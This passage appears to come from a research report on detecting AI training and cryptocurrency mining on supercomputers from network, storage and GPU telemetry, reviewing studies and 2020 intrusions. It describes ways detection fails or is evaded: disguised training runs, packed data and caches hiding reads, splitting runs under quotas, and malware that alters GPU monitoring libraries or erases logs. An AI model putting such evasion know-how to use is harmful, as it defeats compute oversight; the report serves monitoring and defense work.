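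The software next looks for pauses between training steps and counts the distinct transfer sizes between each pair of GPUs within a step. It labels a pair's traffic as pipeline if there is usually only one size, and as data-parallel otherwise. On five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, labels based on one minute of records were 96% accurate, and a correction based on how data-parallel groups connect raised this to 100%. For another job, the reconstructed timing of the training steps was within 0.3% of the program's own profile.

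This is strong evidence that network records can reveal the structure of a training job without access to the program. But the platform is for training language models, so the software treats every group of communicating GPUs as a training job. It would probably also report a training job if it received records from a simulation on a regular grid, because each pair of neighbors would exchange messages of one constant size, which the software would label as pipeline traffic.

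No published study appears to measure how often a classifier confuses AI training with simulation when it has only network counters. The closest work either recognizes scientific programs from MPI logs or analyzes jobs already known to be AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that communication between the chips in a server could reveal what the server is doing, and rates this as moderately feasible. It offers no measurements, and cautions that the communication pattern may not distinguish training from inference, because both spread a model over several chips.

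## How AI training and simulation read and write files

Storage records may also help distinguish AI training from simulation. In the textbook case, a simulation reads a modest input, such as a grid and its starting conditions, then computes for hours. At intervals it saves its state to storage as a checkpoint, so that a failed run can restart from the latest one. Training also writes checkpoints, so the textbook difference is mainly that it reads much more. It reads the whole dataset in a new random order on each pass, called an epoch. If every example is a small file, a run can make millions of small reads.

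In *I/O in Machine Learning Applications on HPC Systems* (2024), Lewis, Bez and Byna survey research on these patterns and add traces from Perlmutter. They used Darshan to record a benchmark that imitates the file access of training. One test imitated U-Net training on 168 medical images, each in its own file of about 153 MB. In the file they plotted, the same process made large, regular reads, covering the whole image once in each of the ten epochs.

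The other test imitated the language model BERT, with 313,530 examples of 2,500 bytes packed into ten files. The reads came in bursts, because all 32 processes waited for each other after every batch. With 48 examples per batch, the expected number of bursts per file and epoch was

313,530 / (32 × 48 × 10) = 20.4, rounded up to 21

The trace showed 21 bursts, and 11 when the team doubled the batch size. Detecting these bursts requires Darshan's extended tracing, which logs the time of every access. The ordinary log contains only totals for each file, such as the number of reads, their sizes, and the share that start where the previous read ended. That share is low if a program jumps around inside a file that holds many examples. If each example has its own file, the program reads each file from start to finish, and shuffling changes only the order in which it opens the files. The totals mostly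 omit that order.

In *Footprinting parallel I/O*, Betke and Kunkel (2019) used file system counters at the German Climate Computing Center to collect both the reads and writes that programs requested and the data that each node exchanged with the storage servers. The two can differ widely because a node keeps recently used file data in spare memory and can answer a repeated read from there.

| File access | Darshan's log | Traffic between the node and shared storage |
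|---|---|---|
| First epoch | Every read, with its size | About the same number of bytes, possibly in larger requests |
| Later epochs, with the data still in memory | Every read again | Little or nothing |
| Later epochs, with a copy on the node's own disk | Every read, under the local path | Nothing |
| Memory-mapped file | The file, but not the bytes read | The bytes the node fetches |
| Checkpoint | Files, number of writes and their sizes | A burst of written bytes |

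A program can access a memory-mapped file as part of its memory, without making the read calls that Darshan counts. In *Tracing IO in Large Language Model Pretraining on HPC*, Elezabawy (2026) tested Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training language models, with both memory-mapped files and ordinary reads.

### Machine learning jobs on Summit

*Characterizing Machine Learning I/O Workloads on Leadership Scale HPC Systems* (Paul, Karimi and Wang, 2021) studied Darshan logs from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Summit ran 845,036 jobs in 2020, and 279,642 of them produced a Darshan log. The team searched the program and file names in the logs for 42 keywords and found 23,389 machine learning jobs, 8.4% of the jobs with logs.

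Some keywords are specific, such as "pytorch", "tensorflow" and ".tfrecord", a file format for training data. Others are general, including "regression", "prediction", "interpolate" and "train". If the search accepted parts of words, "train" would also have matched "strain" and "constraint", common terms in mechanics. In a longer version of the study, *I/O performance analysis of machine learning workloads on leadership scale supercomputer* (2022), Karimi, Paul and Wang write that their method ensures there are no false positives, but the keyword list doesn't support that claim. They acknowledge that they can't tell how many machine learning jobs the search missed.

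Paul and colleagues measured each job's balance of reading and writing as

(bytes read − bytes written) / (bytes read + bytes written)

A job counts as read-intensive at 0.5 or above, which means it read at least three times as much as it wrote. At −0.5 or below it is write-intensive. For jobs that kept all their files on the shared file system, the results were:

| Machine learning jobs | Read-intensive | Write-intensive | Mixed |
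|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 82% | 9% | 8% |
| Chemistry | 77% | 10% | 14% |
| Biology | 43% | 25% | 32% |
| Materials | 21% | 19% | 60% |
| 1–45 nodes, all fields | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| 46–921 nodes, all fields | 56% | 14% | 30% |
| 922 nodes or more, all fields | 79% | 21% | 0% |

Machine learning jobs fit the textbook read-intensive pattern fairly well in computer science and poorly in materials research. A rule that flagged every read-intensive job would have missed about 44% of the machine learning jobs on fewer than 46 nodes, even if all the labels were right. The rule's false-positive rate is unknown because the study gives no matching figures for simulations.

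About 99% of the reads and writes were smaller than 10 MB. Small accesses were expected, but many of these were writes. Biology jobs averaged 29 million reads and 54 million writes of less than 1 MB, and chemistry jobs averaged about 0.9 million reads and 18 million writes. A few extreme jobs could dominate these averages, so they don't describe a typical job. Still, a monitor couldn't identify reads of training data from small access sizes alone.

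The larger gap is the two-thirds of Summit's jobs that left no log. Coverage is no better in more recent data from Polaris, a GPU machine at Argonne. *Expanding Community Access to Real-World HPC Application I/O Characterization Data Using Darshan* (Snyder, Carns and colleagues, 2025) describes 611,606 logs collected there over ten months and estimates that they covered about 20% of the machine's node-hours (nodes multiplied by hours). Monthly coverage ranged from under 5% to over 40%, depending on what the largest projects ran. In the month with the lowest coverage, a single project used more than 40% of the node-hours and left almost no Darshan data. Programs without MPI leave no log on Polaris unless the user turns logging on, so AI training could be much rarer in the logs than on the machine.

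### Caches and data formats

Rereading the dataset is the most distinctive part of the textbook pattern, but the reads in later epochs may never reach shared storage. According to Lewis, Bez and Byna, researchers disagree about how often this happens. Some point out that many supercomputers have enough storage in their nodes to hold the dataset, while others point out that some machines lack that storage and some datasets are too large for it.

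A cache could have cut the U-Net benchmark's reads from shared storage to about a tenth. The dataset was about 26 GB, and each node had roughly ten times as much memory. The test used no cache, so it read about 257 GB over ten epochs. If each node had cached the files it read and needed the same files in every epoch, the test would have read about 26 GB, all in the first epoch. On the storage servers, this would look much like a simulation loading a large input.

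Users can also copy data to a disk inside the node, but few seem to do so. On Summit, where each node had a 1.6 TB drive, only 1,046 of the 23,389 machine learning jobs used one. On Polaris, only 1.5% of the logged runs that used standard Unix file calls accessed the local disks. Caching in memory is probably a more common reason for missing reads, since the operating system does it automatically.

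A small experiment supports this. For *Benchmarking Storage Systems for Machine Learning Workloads Using NIO Bench*, Morris, Mistreanu and Louie (2026) trained six kinds of model, each on a single GPU, and recorded every file-related request to the operating system. Most requests took less than a millisecond because the data was already in memory. Preparing data, loading models and saving files together took less than 15% of the running time.

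The six models also differed widely in how they read and wrote files. An image model that went through 118,000 photographs ten times made about 12 million requests. A reinforcement learning model that learned to play a video game made almost none, because it generated its training data as it played. A diffusion model, which generates images, wrote checkpoints in bursts of 2 to 3.5 GB per second. A detector that relied on dataset reads would find the image model but miss the reinforcement learning model.

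The 12 million requests were easy to miss. Morris and colleagues also ran a tracer inside the main Python program, and it recorded only about 13 operations for the image model because separate worker processes did the reading. Darshan has had trouble with such workers too. It normally writes its log during an orderly shutdown, but its developers at Argonne National Laboratory report that some of the worker processes PyTorch commonly uses exit immediately.

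The data format can hide the pattern as well. ImageNet, a standard image collection, has about 1.4 million files with an average size of 113 KB. RefinedWeb, a text collection for language models, is almost 20 times as large but has only 2,858 files of about 1 GB each. When many examples are packed into one file, a program can read it in large blocks and shuffle the examples in memory. Darshan would then record a few large, orderly reads, like those of a simulation loading its grid, although the model received the examples in random order.

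### How little a language model reads

Text is very compact compared with the computation it requires. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) gives the training speed of a language model with 70 billion weights on Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer. On 256 nodes, each GPU processed about 750 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes these nodes as having four GPUs each. The BERT benchmark used 2,500 bytes for an example, and BERT's sequences are 512 tokens long, so 5 bytes per token is a reasonable estimate:

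256 nodes × 4 GPUs × 750 tokens = 768,000 tokens per second

768,000 tokens × 5 bytes = 3.84 MB per second

That is the total for 1,024 GPUs, so each node reads only 15 KB per second, or 75 KB between samples taken five seconds apart. Ordinary background activity could easily hide reads this small. A GPU training an image model on ImageNet files at an assumed 1,000 images per second would need 113 MB per second, about 30,000 times as much as a GPU in the language example.

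Checkpoints can make the language model's training job look like a simulation. At 3.84 MB per second, the job reads about 332 GB of text a day. A checkpoint containing only the 70 billion weights, at 2 bytes each, takes 140 GB. With three checkpoints a day, the job writes more than it reads, and with eight it would be write-intensive by the Summit definition. Real checkpoints are often larger because they also contain the data needed to resume training. Slides from an Argonne presentation, published by the storage industry association SNIA (2025), give checkpoint sizes of 1 GB to 16 TB for language models. Training also often goes through most of the text only once or a few times, so there may be little rereading to detect.

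Checkpoints might still help distinguish training from simulation. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) explains that training software such as DeepSpeed splits a checkpoint into many pieces, producing hundreds of files per process. This puts a heavy load on the part of the file system that creates and finds files, and Darshan can record this load. But simulations can also write separate files from every process, and developers can change how a checkpoint is split without changing the training.

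Checkpoints are more useful for telling training from inference. Lewis, Bez and Byna note that inference on stored data often reads it in large continuous blocks and seldom needs to save model weights. But programs that analyze simulation results can have the same pattern, and some jobs combine simulation with machine learning.

### Groups of jobs with similar file behavior

Instead of starting with labels, several teams have let an algorithm group jobs by how they use storage. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *HPC Workload Characterization Using Feature Selection and Clustering*, used Darshan logs from four months on Cori. They kept only records with more than 1 GB of reading and writing, which left 62,946 records from 353 applications. Three groups gave the best separation:

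- small jobs with a few hundred processes, which mostly made accesses of less than 1 MB
- medium-sized jobs with about 1,000 processes, dominated by reads and with many accesses larger than 1 MB
- very large jobs with more than 70,000 processes on average, which made small accesses and opened many files

These groups reflect the size of a job and how it uses storage. With 353 applications in three groups, each group must contain many different programs, and the team didn't check whether programs of the same type ended up together. Using 15 groups didn't help, because one group held most of the data and nine had no distinctive features. Cori's nodes had no GPUs, and the data were from 2017 and 2018, so most of the read-dominated jobs were probably simulation or data analysis rather than AI training.

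Betke and Kunkel tried to preserve more of what happens during a job. They sampled 13 file-system measures every five seconds on the climate center's computer, Mistral, and cut each job into ten-minute windows. For every measure, they calculated 12 statistics over time on each node, then 12 statistics of each result across the nodes. This gave 12 × 12 × 13 = 1,872 numbers per window. A clustering algorithm sorted the windows into eight classes, and a job's "footprint" was the share of its windows in each class. For example, one job had 44 of its 72 windows in one class, so its footprint entry for that class was 0.61.

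The team then grouped jobs with similar footprints. One group contained 404 jobs, of which a separate score classed 395 as heavy users of storage, a precision of 97.8% and 81% of all 487 heavy users. These are good results for finding jobs that burden the file system, but the researchers calculated the score from the same 13 measures, with thresholds they called highly subjective, so the result doesn't show that the footprints identify programs. Betke and Kunkel could describe only a few of the eight window classes, and one class held 91% of the windows.

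The windows with heavy storage use had high read rates and many requests to look up or open files. The jobs in these windows were probably climate models or analysis of their output, because the machine served climate research and the team had excluded jobs from the machine's small GPU section. A detector that treated heavy reading as a sign of AI training would have flagged many of these jobs.

The newest method, SAGE, is much faster and was tested on far more data. In *Fast and Actionable Classification of HPC I/O Time Series*, Gonthier, Teylo and colleagues (2026) tested it on 819,771 traces from two systems, counting a job's reads and writes separately. SAGE cuts each trace into windows of five samples and gives each window a letter for its shape and a number for its speed level. A trace might become A2 B3 B3 A3, where B3 is a particular rise and fall at the third-slowest level. SAGE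 then stretches or shortens these sequences to the same length and groups the similar ones.

The resulting groups describe when jobs use storage, such as throughout the run or only at the end. In simulated scheduling, Gonthier and colleagues used the groups to separate jobs with overlapping reads. This reduced the slowdown from sharing storage by up to 24% compared with assigning jobs in rotation. They didn't compare the groups with application names or types, so it is unknown whether AI training jobs would form their own group.

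Two of the method's steps would make that harder. Adjusting all traces to one length hides how often a job repeats its reads or checkpoints, and the team recommends a separate tool for measuring this. SAGE also sets every rate below 1 MiB per second to zero. If the language model in the example above ran on 64 nodes at the same speed per GPU and read steadily, it would need only 0.96 MB per second, so its read trace would be empty.

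Paul and colleagues planned to build a tool that could recognize machine learning in Darshan logs without keywords, which would be a more direct test than grouping, but their 2022 study still used the keyword list. *IOSage* (2026), a classifier for Darshan logs, identifies the causes of slow file access instead of the type of program. Its test design would also suit an AI detector, because the researchers separately score the 158 of 488 test runs that share neither a configuration nor a job with a training run.

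## Cryptocurrency mining: the incidents and the detectors

Supercomputer centers have more practical experience catching cryptocurrency miners than catching any other forbidden program. The published record covers both real incidents and purpose-built detectors, so readers can compare how well telemetry detects miners in tests with how centers have actually found them.

A miner combines a batch of transactions with a trial number and computes a hash of the result, changing the number until the hash is below a target. The miner then earns new coins. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) explains that mining doesn't cover its electricity costs without specialized hardware, but can be very profitable on stolen computing time.

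### The shutdowns of May 2020

On May 11, 2020, the University of Edinburgh reported an attack on the login nodes of ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer. Over the following week, centers in Germany and Switzerland also shut down systems or cut off outside access. The table draws on lists in DatacenterDynamics and in Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers*, and on statements quoted by Duo and WeLiveSecurity (2020).

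| Center | What it closed | What it announced |
|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | User access to the system | A "security exploitation" on the login nodes |
| bwHPC, Baden-Württemberg | Five clusters: Hawk, bwUniCluster 2.0, ForHLR II, BinAC and JUSTUS | "Security incidents" |
| Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) | Outside access to the affected machines | A security incident |
| Jülich Supercomputing Centre | JURECA, JUDAC and JUWELS | A security incident |
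| Technical University of Dresden | Taurus | No details of an intrusion |
| Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) | External access | Malicious activity and illegal access |

The intruders moved between centers with stolen login credentials. Many researchers have accounts at several centers, and they usually log in through SSH, a standard tool for remote access, with a private key stored in a file. A passphrase should protect the key, but users can leave it blank. Davenport (2026) points out in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* that an SSH user's files also list the other systems the user has visited. An intruder who takes over one account may therefore find both a working key and a list of places to try it.

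None of the announcements in the table mentions mining. The mining claim came from the security team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), a federation of research computing centers, which warned that a group was attacking academic data centers "for CPU mining purposes" (quoted in Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks*). The team described two incidents that might or might not be related. SecurityWeek's *Crypto-Mining Campaign Hits European Supercomputers* reports that the attackers used some machines to mine the currency Monero and others to relay mining traffic or hide their own connections.

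The evidence of mining may apply to only one of the two incidents. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) reports that the compromised machines in the first incident contacted a mining pool, a server that coordinates miners and shares out the earnings. In the second, the intruders used one program to gain full control of a machine and another to erase their traces from its logs. Cado Security connects the UK attacks to this second incident. Both incidents included logins from the same compromised machine in Kraków, so one group may have been responsible for both, but that wouldn't prove it mined at every center it entered.

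EGI (2020) said on May 20 that mining malware had affected the attacked facilities "in some instances" and said it had no evidence of attacks on its own federation's data centers.

Press reports were less careful. ZDNet's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency* put mining in its headline but acknowledged that none of the centers it listed had published details. SiliconANGLE's *Supercomputers in Europe hacked to run cryptocurrency mining software* (2020) said that both of EGI's incidents involved mining and that the software ran only at night to avoid discovery, but called the true motive unknown. A later survey of attacks on education, *Understanding Cyber Threats Against the Universities, Colleges, and Schools* (2023), listed ARCHER as infected with mining malware, which Edinburgh's announcement doesn't support.

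A shutdown doesn't prove that anyone broke in. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record that Isambard, a regional UK machine, went offline because of the incident even though its staff had found no evidence of access.

### How the intrusions came to light

Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, whose supercomputer, Balena, had about 400 users. A member of staff received an email about ARCHER late on May 11, and the team began work the next afternoon. The team found that one affected account also had access to Balena, but at first saw no sign that the intruders had gained full control. On May 13 the system administrator concluded that the intruders had compromised Balena, and the team took it offline.

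That evening, the team received another UK center's description of the intruders' files. The checksum of the log-erasing program matches one on Cado Security's list, which supports the link to EGI's second incident. Bath found signs of unauthorized access and preparatory work, but Davenport doesn't report a miner on Balena. He and others doubted that mining was the motive and thought it might be camouflage.

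The warning had reached the UK through Cray, ARCHER's manufacturer. Jülich told Cray's German branch, which told the British branch, which told ARCHER. Bath later treated May 3 to 15 as the period of the attack, so the intruders may have been active on Balena for eight days before the first email arrived.

The clues in Davenport's timeline were warnings from other centers, an account with access to more than one system, and suspicious files. No step involves job telemetry. CSCS said it had detected malicious activity, but the reports don't explain how, and Davenport doesn't say what first alerted Jülich. No public evidence shows that job telemetry exposed any of the 2020 intrusions, though it could have helped at a center that released no details.

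A job classifier might have missed these miners anyway. Intruders with full control of a node can start a program there without submitting a job, so the scheduler's log has no entry for it. The Perlmutter study, for example, discarded GPU samples that matched no job. Looking for nodes that are busy when the scheduler has assigned them nothing would be more useful for this kind of intrusion. If a miner shares a node with a user's job, though, the node's readings combine the two.

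Ordinary load readings did help in a later case. CERN's *Computer Security* describes an attack on a site in the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, which processes data from CERN's particle collider. Intruders controlled dozens of servers there and mined cryptocurrency for months until the site discovered them in October 2024. According to CERN's *Incident Report* (2024), which appears to cover the same case, the investigation began when an administrator noticed unusually high load on a node. Malicious software was hiding the miner from the usual list of running programs, so the list didn't show what was causing the load.

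Slides by WLCG (2025), the organization that runs the grid, confirm that the attackers aimed to mine cryptocurrency and had access for months. They may have gone unnoticed that long partly because high load is normal on a machine built for continuous physics computing. CERN estimates that the recovery would take 30 to 40 person-months and cost the site about 10% of its investment in computing hardware.

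Staff can also misread high load. *Malware incident* (Pooyan, 2024), a log entry from a physics laboratory at the University of California, Riverside, describes a miner that ran under the name of a Linux memory-management process. Pooyan noticed the high processor use but first tried to fix it by changing the memory settings. The miner ran for about two days.

Real-time analysis remains difficult even at centers with long experience of such attacks. The abstract of *Cybersecurity at the Speed of HPC* (HEPiX, 2025), a talk on security measures at CSCS, describes managing and analyzing large data flows in real time as a particular weakness.

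### Insiders and other outsiders

A job classifier is better suited to detecting an insider who mines through the ordinary job queue, because the center can match the telemetry readings to a job and its user.

Three studies mention cases of mining by insiders, but they give few details and don't explain how the centers caught the miners. *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* cites the misuse of Harvard's research computers to mine Dogecoin, which came to light in 2014. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), a study of recognizing programs by their power use, mentions researchers caught in 2014 mining on a US National Science Foundation machine. *SIREN* cites a February 2018 report that nuclear engineers in Russia had mined on their laboratory's supercomputer.

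Jake Moore of the security company ESET told WeLiveSecurity that the 2020 attacks seemed to be the first on supercomputers carried out entirely from outside. *Canadian Extradited to US Over Cryptomining Hacks on University Supercomputers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a recent US case that also involves alleged outsiders. A federal grand jury indicted two Canadian men on charges of secretly mining the currency Electroneum on university supercomputers for years. Canada has extradited one of them, according to *Officials extradite Canadian man to US for alleged cryptomining spree* (Kapko, 2026). If the charges are accurate, miners can remain on university machines far longer than the few minutes or seconds of data that published detectors need.

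### Taxonomist's test on miners

Ates and colleagues ran five miners and a password cracker on Volta. The miners ran in benchmark mode, performing their usual calculations without contributing to a real currency. Taxonomist, trained only on its scientific benchmarks, correctly labeled nearly all of these runs "unknown".

Nearly all of the 58,366 ordinary user jobs were also labeled unknown, so the label doesn't distinguish mining from other work. If ten mining jobs had been among them, an alarm for every unknown program would have caught those ten, but only about 0.02% of the alarms would have been correct.

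The password cracker may also have accounted for most of the test runs. It had 194 different inputs, while the five miners had 16 in total. If every input ran equally often, more than 90% of the runs were password cracking.

A center could add a classifier trained on miners. Ates and colleagues suggest using Taxonomist's labels to raise alarms about mining, but they don't report training a classifier on miners.

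### Processor counters on two laptops

Gangwal and colleagues trained a classifier on miners for 11 currencies, each with a different mining algorithm, and on 11 ordinary programs, including the molecular dynamics code NAMD, a random forest, video encoding, video calls and a computer game. They ran their tests on two laptops with different Intel processors. The "HPC" in their title stands for hardware performance counters, not high-performance computing.

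For each program, the team collected 50 samples of 30 seconds. It read 28 events ten times a second, including instructions, cache misses and page faults, which gave 8,400 readings per sample. It then computed twelve statistics per event, reducing each sample to 336 numbers. The team trained on 90% of the samples, tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times with new random splits.

| Test with a random forest | First laptop | Second laptop |
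|---|---|---|
| Mining or not: accuracy | 100% | 99.9% |
| Mining or not: precision | 100% | 99.9% |
| Mining or not: recall | 100% | 99.9% |
| Which currency: accuracy | 98.7% | 98.6% |

Each split left 110 samples for testing, so an accuracy of 99.9% is about one error in 1,100 classifications. The paper doesn't give a false-positive rate. If that one error was a false alarm, the rate was about 0.2%, since half the test samples came from ordinary programs.

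A supercomputer center can't use that figure to predict how often the classifier would raise a false alarm. The training and test data both included samples of all 11 ordinary programs, so the classifier was never tested on an ordinary program that was absent from its training data. Also, half of the samples came from mining, a far higher share than any center should expect.

The team did test unfamiliar miners, training the classifier on one of three Bitcoin mining programs and testing it on another. Accuracy was about 99.7% or higher. If the split was the same as before, only five of the 110 test samples came from the unfamiliar program, but missing all five would have reduced accuracy to 95.5%, so the classifier must have recognized nearly all of them. This makes sense because every Bitcoin miner has to perform the same core calculation. The team didn't hold out a whole mining algorithm.

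Five-second samples were enough for a high score. A classifier trained on one laptop also worked on another computer with the same processor, but not on one with a different processor. A center would also need finer data than most keep, because the team recorded each program separately, ten times a second.

### GPU miners and newer detectors

Gangwal and colleagues expected their method to work on GPUs but left testing it there to future work. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) reports a small experiment on one NVIDIA L40S GPU. The researchers recorded 20 readings under six conditions, including a stand-in for a miner, inference, and sustained matrix multiplication, which they labeled "training". While the stand-in ran, the GPU drew extra power and kept its clocks high, but its reported utilization was zero. The researchers treat this mismatch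 as characteristic of mining.

This probably would not hold for real miners, because a miner that computes without pause should show near 100% utilization under NVIDIA's definition. The zero could come from the stand-in program or from how the researchers took the readings.

Treating steady matrix multiplication as AI training could also easily lead a detector to mislabel a miner of the currency Pearl. Pearl miners multiply random matrices, according to Uko (2026) in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*. The reported total works out at 350 watts per GPU, close to the 349 watts that "training" drew in the L40S experiment, though the match is a coincidence because the GPUs are different models. The usual assumption that mining and AI use different arithmetic therefore no longer holds for every currency. Traffic between GPUs might still distinguish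 the two, since a miner has no gradients to combine.

Centers can also detect miners by their external network traffic, since miners have to receive work and return results. *CryptoCatch* (2026) classifies connections by how their traffic varies over time and reports an F1 score of 0.99. To reduce false alarms, it then probes suspected servers, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier. This step correctly identified 98.66% of the mining pool addresses in its dataset. The 2020 attackers would have been harder to detect this way, because they passed mining traffic through other compromised machines and, according to Cado Security, probably ran their own pool.

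Detectors that run on the affected machine can look at individual programs. *CryptoGuard* (2025), for example, combines detection and response on Linux cloud servers. But intruders who control a machine can interfere with its measurements. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (November 2026) described malware that altered the NVIDIA library many monitoring tools use to read GPU activity.

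### Why AI training is harder to police

A miner repeats one fixed calculation, so almost any few seconds of its work resemble the next few. The number of mining algorithms is also limited, and Gangwal and colleagues argue that a new currency's algorithm has to become public before many people will mine it, which gives defenders time to collect examples. By contrast, AI training includes loading data, training steps, tests and checkpoints, and it varies with the model, the data and the number of GPUs. Developers can also train a new kind of model without publishing anything about it. Because other programs can have similar average power and utilization, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* adds measures of rhythm to those averages.

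Mining and model training also differ in how much a user loses by disguising them. Mining income depends directly on how many hashes are computed, so Gangwal and colleagues assume that attackers won't add extra calculations to change the miner's pattern. Someone training a model might accept a slower run, since the model would still be useful at the end.

The largest difference is that centers normally forbid mining altogether but usually permit AI training. Confirming that a program is a miner therefore also confirms a violation, however many nodes it used and for however long. At Indiana University, AI programs accounted for most of the GPU hours studied, so an alarm for every training job there would mostly have flagged legitimate work.

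A rule about AI training therefore has to specify a kind or amount of training. Suppose a center allows each project 100,000 GPU-hours of training. A job on eight GPUs for ten hours uses 80 GPU-hours and is within the limit, while a job on 1,024 GPUs for ten days uses 245,760 and exceeds it. A perfect detector of AI training would give both jobs the same label. The scheduler's log records the number of GPUs and the hours, but a user could divide the larger run into 25 jobs of 9.6 hours each, restarting from a checkpoint every time. If the limit applied to each model instead of each project, the center would have to establish that all 25 jobs trained the same model.

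## Laboratory tests of GPU telemetry on AI training

A center has to recognize AI training before it can enforce any rule about it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* is the most direct test of whether GPU telemetry allows this. Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia published it in June 2026. Unlike the MIT challenge, it includes programs unrelated to AI, so it can report a false-positive rate.

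### Nine readings a second

Rahman and Tajdari carried out 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data-center GPU. Each run used one machine and at most eight GPUs. Once a second, they recorded nine readings from NVML: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Collecting these readings needs no special setup and doesn't measurably slow the program.

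| Kind of run | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | ResNet, BERT, language models with 7 to 70 billion weights |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training made to look like other work |
| Inference | 352 | Language models, image classification, speech recognition |
| Scientific computing | 65 | Fourier transforms, n-body simulation |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 | |
| Rendering and video processing | 36 | Blender, FFmpeg |
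| Idle GPU | 34 | |
| Other non-AI work | 14 | |

The runs averaged less than three minutes each and took about 65 hours of clock time in total. The Perlmutter study discarded jobs that short.

The main classifier uses 166 numbers computed from each 30-second window, with a new window starting every 15 seconds. Of these, 117 are summary statistics, 13 for each reading, similar to those Taxonomist uses. Most of the others describe how readings change over time or relate to each other. They include the slope of memory use, the strongest cycle in power draw, the share of time the GPU is idle, and how soon memory use levels off.

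Fifteen of the numbers are autocorrelations, which measure how closely a series resembles a copy of itself shifted by a few seconds. Suppose a GPU's power switches between 300 and 500 watts every second. The autocorrelation is close to −1 for a one-second shift, which lines up high readings with low ones, and close to 1 for a two-second shift, which lines up highs with highs. If the same readings came in random order, both values would be near 0, but the average, minimum and maximum would be unchanged. Autocorrelation therefore keeps some of the information about order that Taxonomist and Minos discard.

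A random forest of 400 trees then labels each window as training or not. For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari describe a two-stage version. The first stage uses all the features to decide whether the work is AI. The second separates training from inference and leaves out features such as average power and memory use, because these depend heavily on the model and the GPU.

In this design, only the first stage is trained to classify simulations as non-AI. If it misclassifies a simulation as AI, the second stage will label that simulation as either training or inference, because it has no other classes.

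### Accuracy on new runs, programs and GPUs

The researchers divided the runs into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, in rotation. The random forest reached these scores on 30-second windows:

- accuracy: 98.2%
- recall: 98.9%
- false-positive rate: 3.06%
- precision: 97.4%

The precision applies only to this mix of work, in which more than half of the windows were training.

All windows from a run stayed on the same side of the split, which avoids the leakage that may have inflated the MIT scores. But each distinct workload had roughly nine runs, so the classifier had usually been trained on other runs of the program it was tested on. In a stricter test on undisguised work, the researchers left out one workload at a time, and average accuracy dropped slightly, to 97.6%. However, if the 93 undisguised workloads listed in the paper counted equally, the classifier could have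 mislabeled every window of two of them and still averaged 97.8%.

The results on unfamiliar hardware are better than any in the earlier studies, which mostly tested on one machine. When the team trained classifiers on eight of nine GPU models and tested them on the one left out, accuracy was 100% for every model except the B200, for which the paper gives 99.8% in one place and 99.4% in another. Variety in the training data seems essential. Classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-center GPUs, while those trained on one data-center GPU stayed above 90% on the others.

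These tests used different GPUs but probably the same programs, since the team ran many of the same workloads on several GPU models. A center that buys new GPUs could expect a classifier like this to keep recognizing programs it was trained on. The 100% scores don't show that it would correctly label a new simulation code, even on a GPU it was trained on.

The perfect scores are also hard to reconcile with the false-positive rate. Rahman and Tajdari write that the pooled classifier is 100% accurate on new runs of undisguised workloads, but 3.06% of the non-training windows were false positives. Those windows must all come from undisguised work, because every disguised run is training. The two figures probably come from different tests. The perfect scores may belong to classifiers that never learned from disguised training. A classifier that has learned to treat inference-like or simulation-like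 readings as possible training may well make more mistakes on real inference and simulation. For a center that wants to catch users who hide their training, 3.06% is the safer figure to assume.

The classifier averaged 95.2% accuracy on kinds of disguise absent from its training data, excluding those designed with inside knowledge of the classifier. It detected only 42.6% of the hardest kind.

Accuracy hardly depended on the length of the window, at 98.15% with five seconds of data and between 98.2% and 99.0% with 15 seconds or more. A five-second window holds only about five readings, too few to calculate an autocorrelation over ten or twenty seconds or to detect a slow cycle. Such longer patterns therefore can't account for most of the accuracy, at least on this set of programs. Levels and short-term changes seem to be enough to tell the programs apart, perhaps because the programs differ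 so much.

Centers may still be unable to apply the method to their existing records. Perlmutter takes a reading every ten seconds, which gives three readings per 30-second window, and the researchers leave the effect of other sampling rates to future work.

### Sixty-five scientific runs

Scientific computing accounted for 65 of the 185 non-AI runs and 4.6% of all runs. More than half of the non-AI runs were mining, rendering, video processing or an idle GPU. An idle GPU is a useful baseline, but few classifiers would label it as training.

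The paper describes the scientific runs only as work "e.g. fast Fourier transform, n-body simulation" and names no production code such as GROMACS, LAMMPS or a climate model. The number of different scientific programs is also unclear, but it must be small. The paper reports 19 non-AI workloads in one passage and 16 in another, and both totals also include mining, rendering, idling and everything else. Most of the 65 runs must therefore be repeats of a few programs, often on different GPUs.

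A Fourier transform running alone probably gives steadier readings than a production code, which also waits for other nodes and saves its state. Some codes alternate between the CPU and the GPU. In the Minos experiments, each iteration of the materials code LSMS lasted tens of seconds. The code left the GPU near its idle power of about 170 watts for most of that time and used it in bursts to invert matrices. With one reading a second, this would produce a slow, regular cycle like the one the power features might pick up in a training run with long steps.

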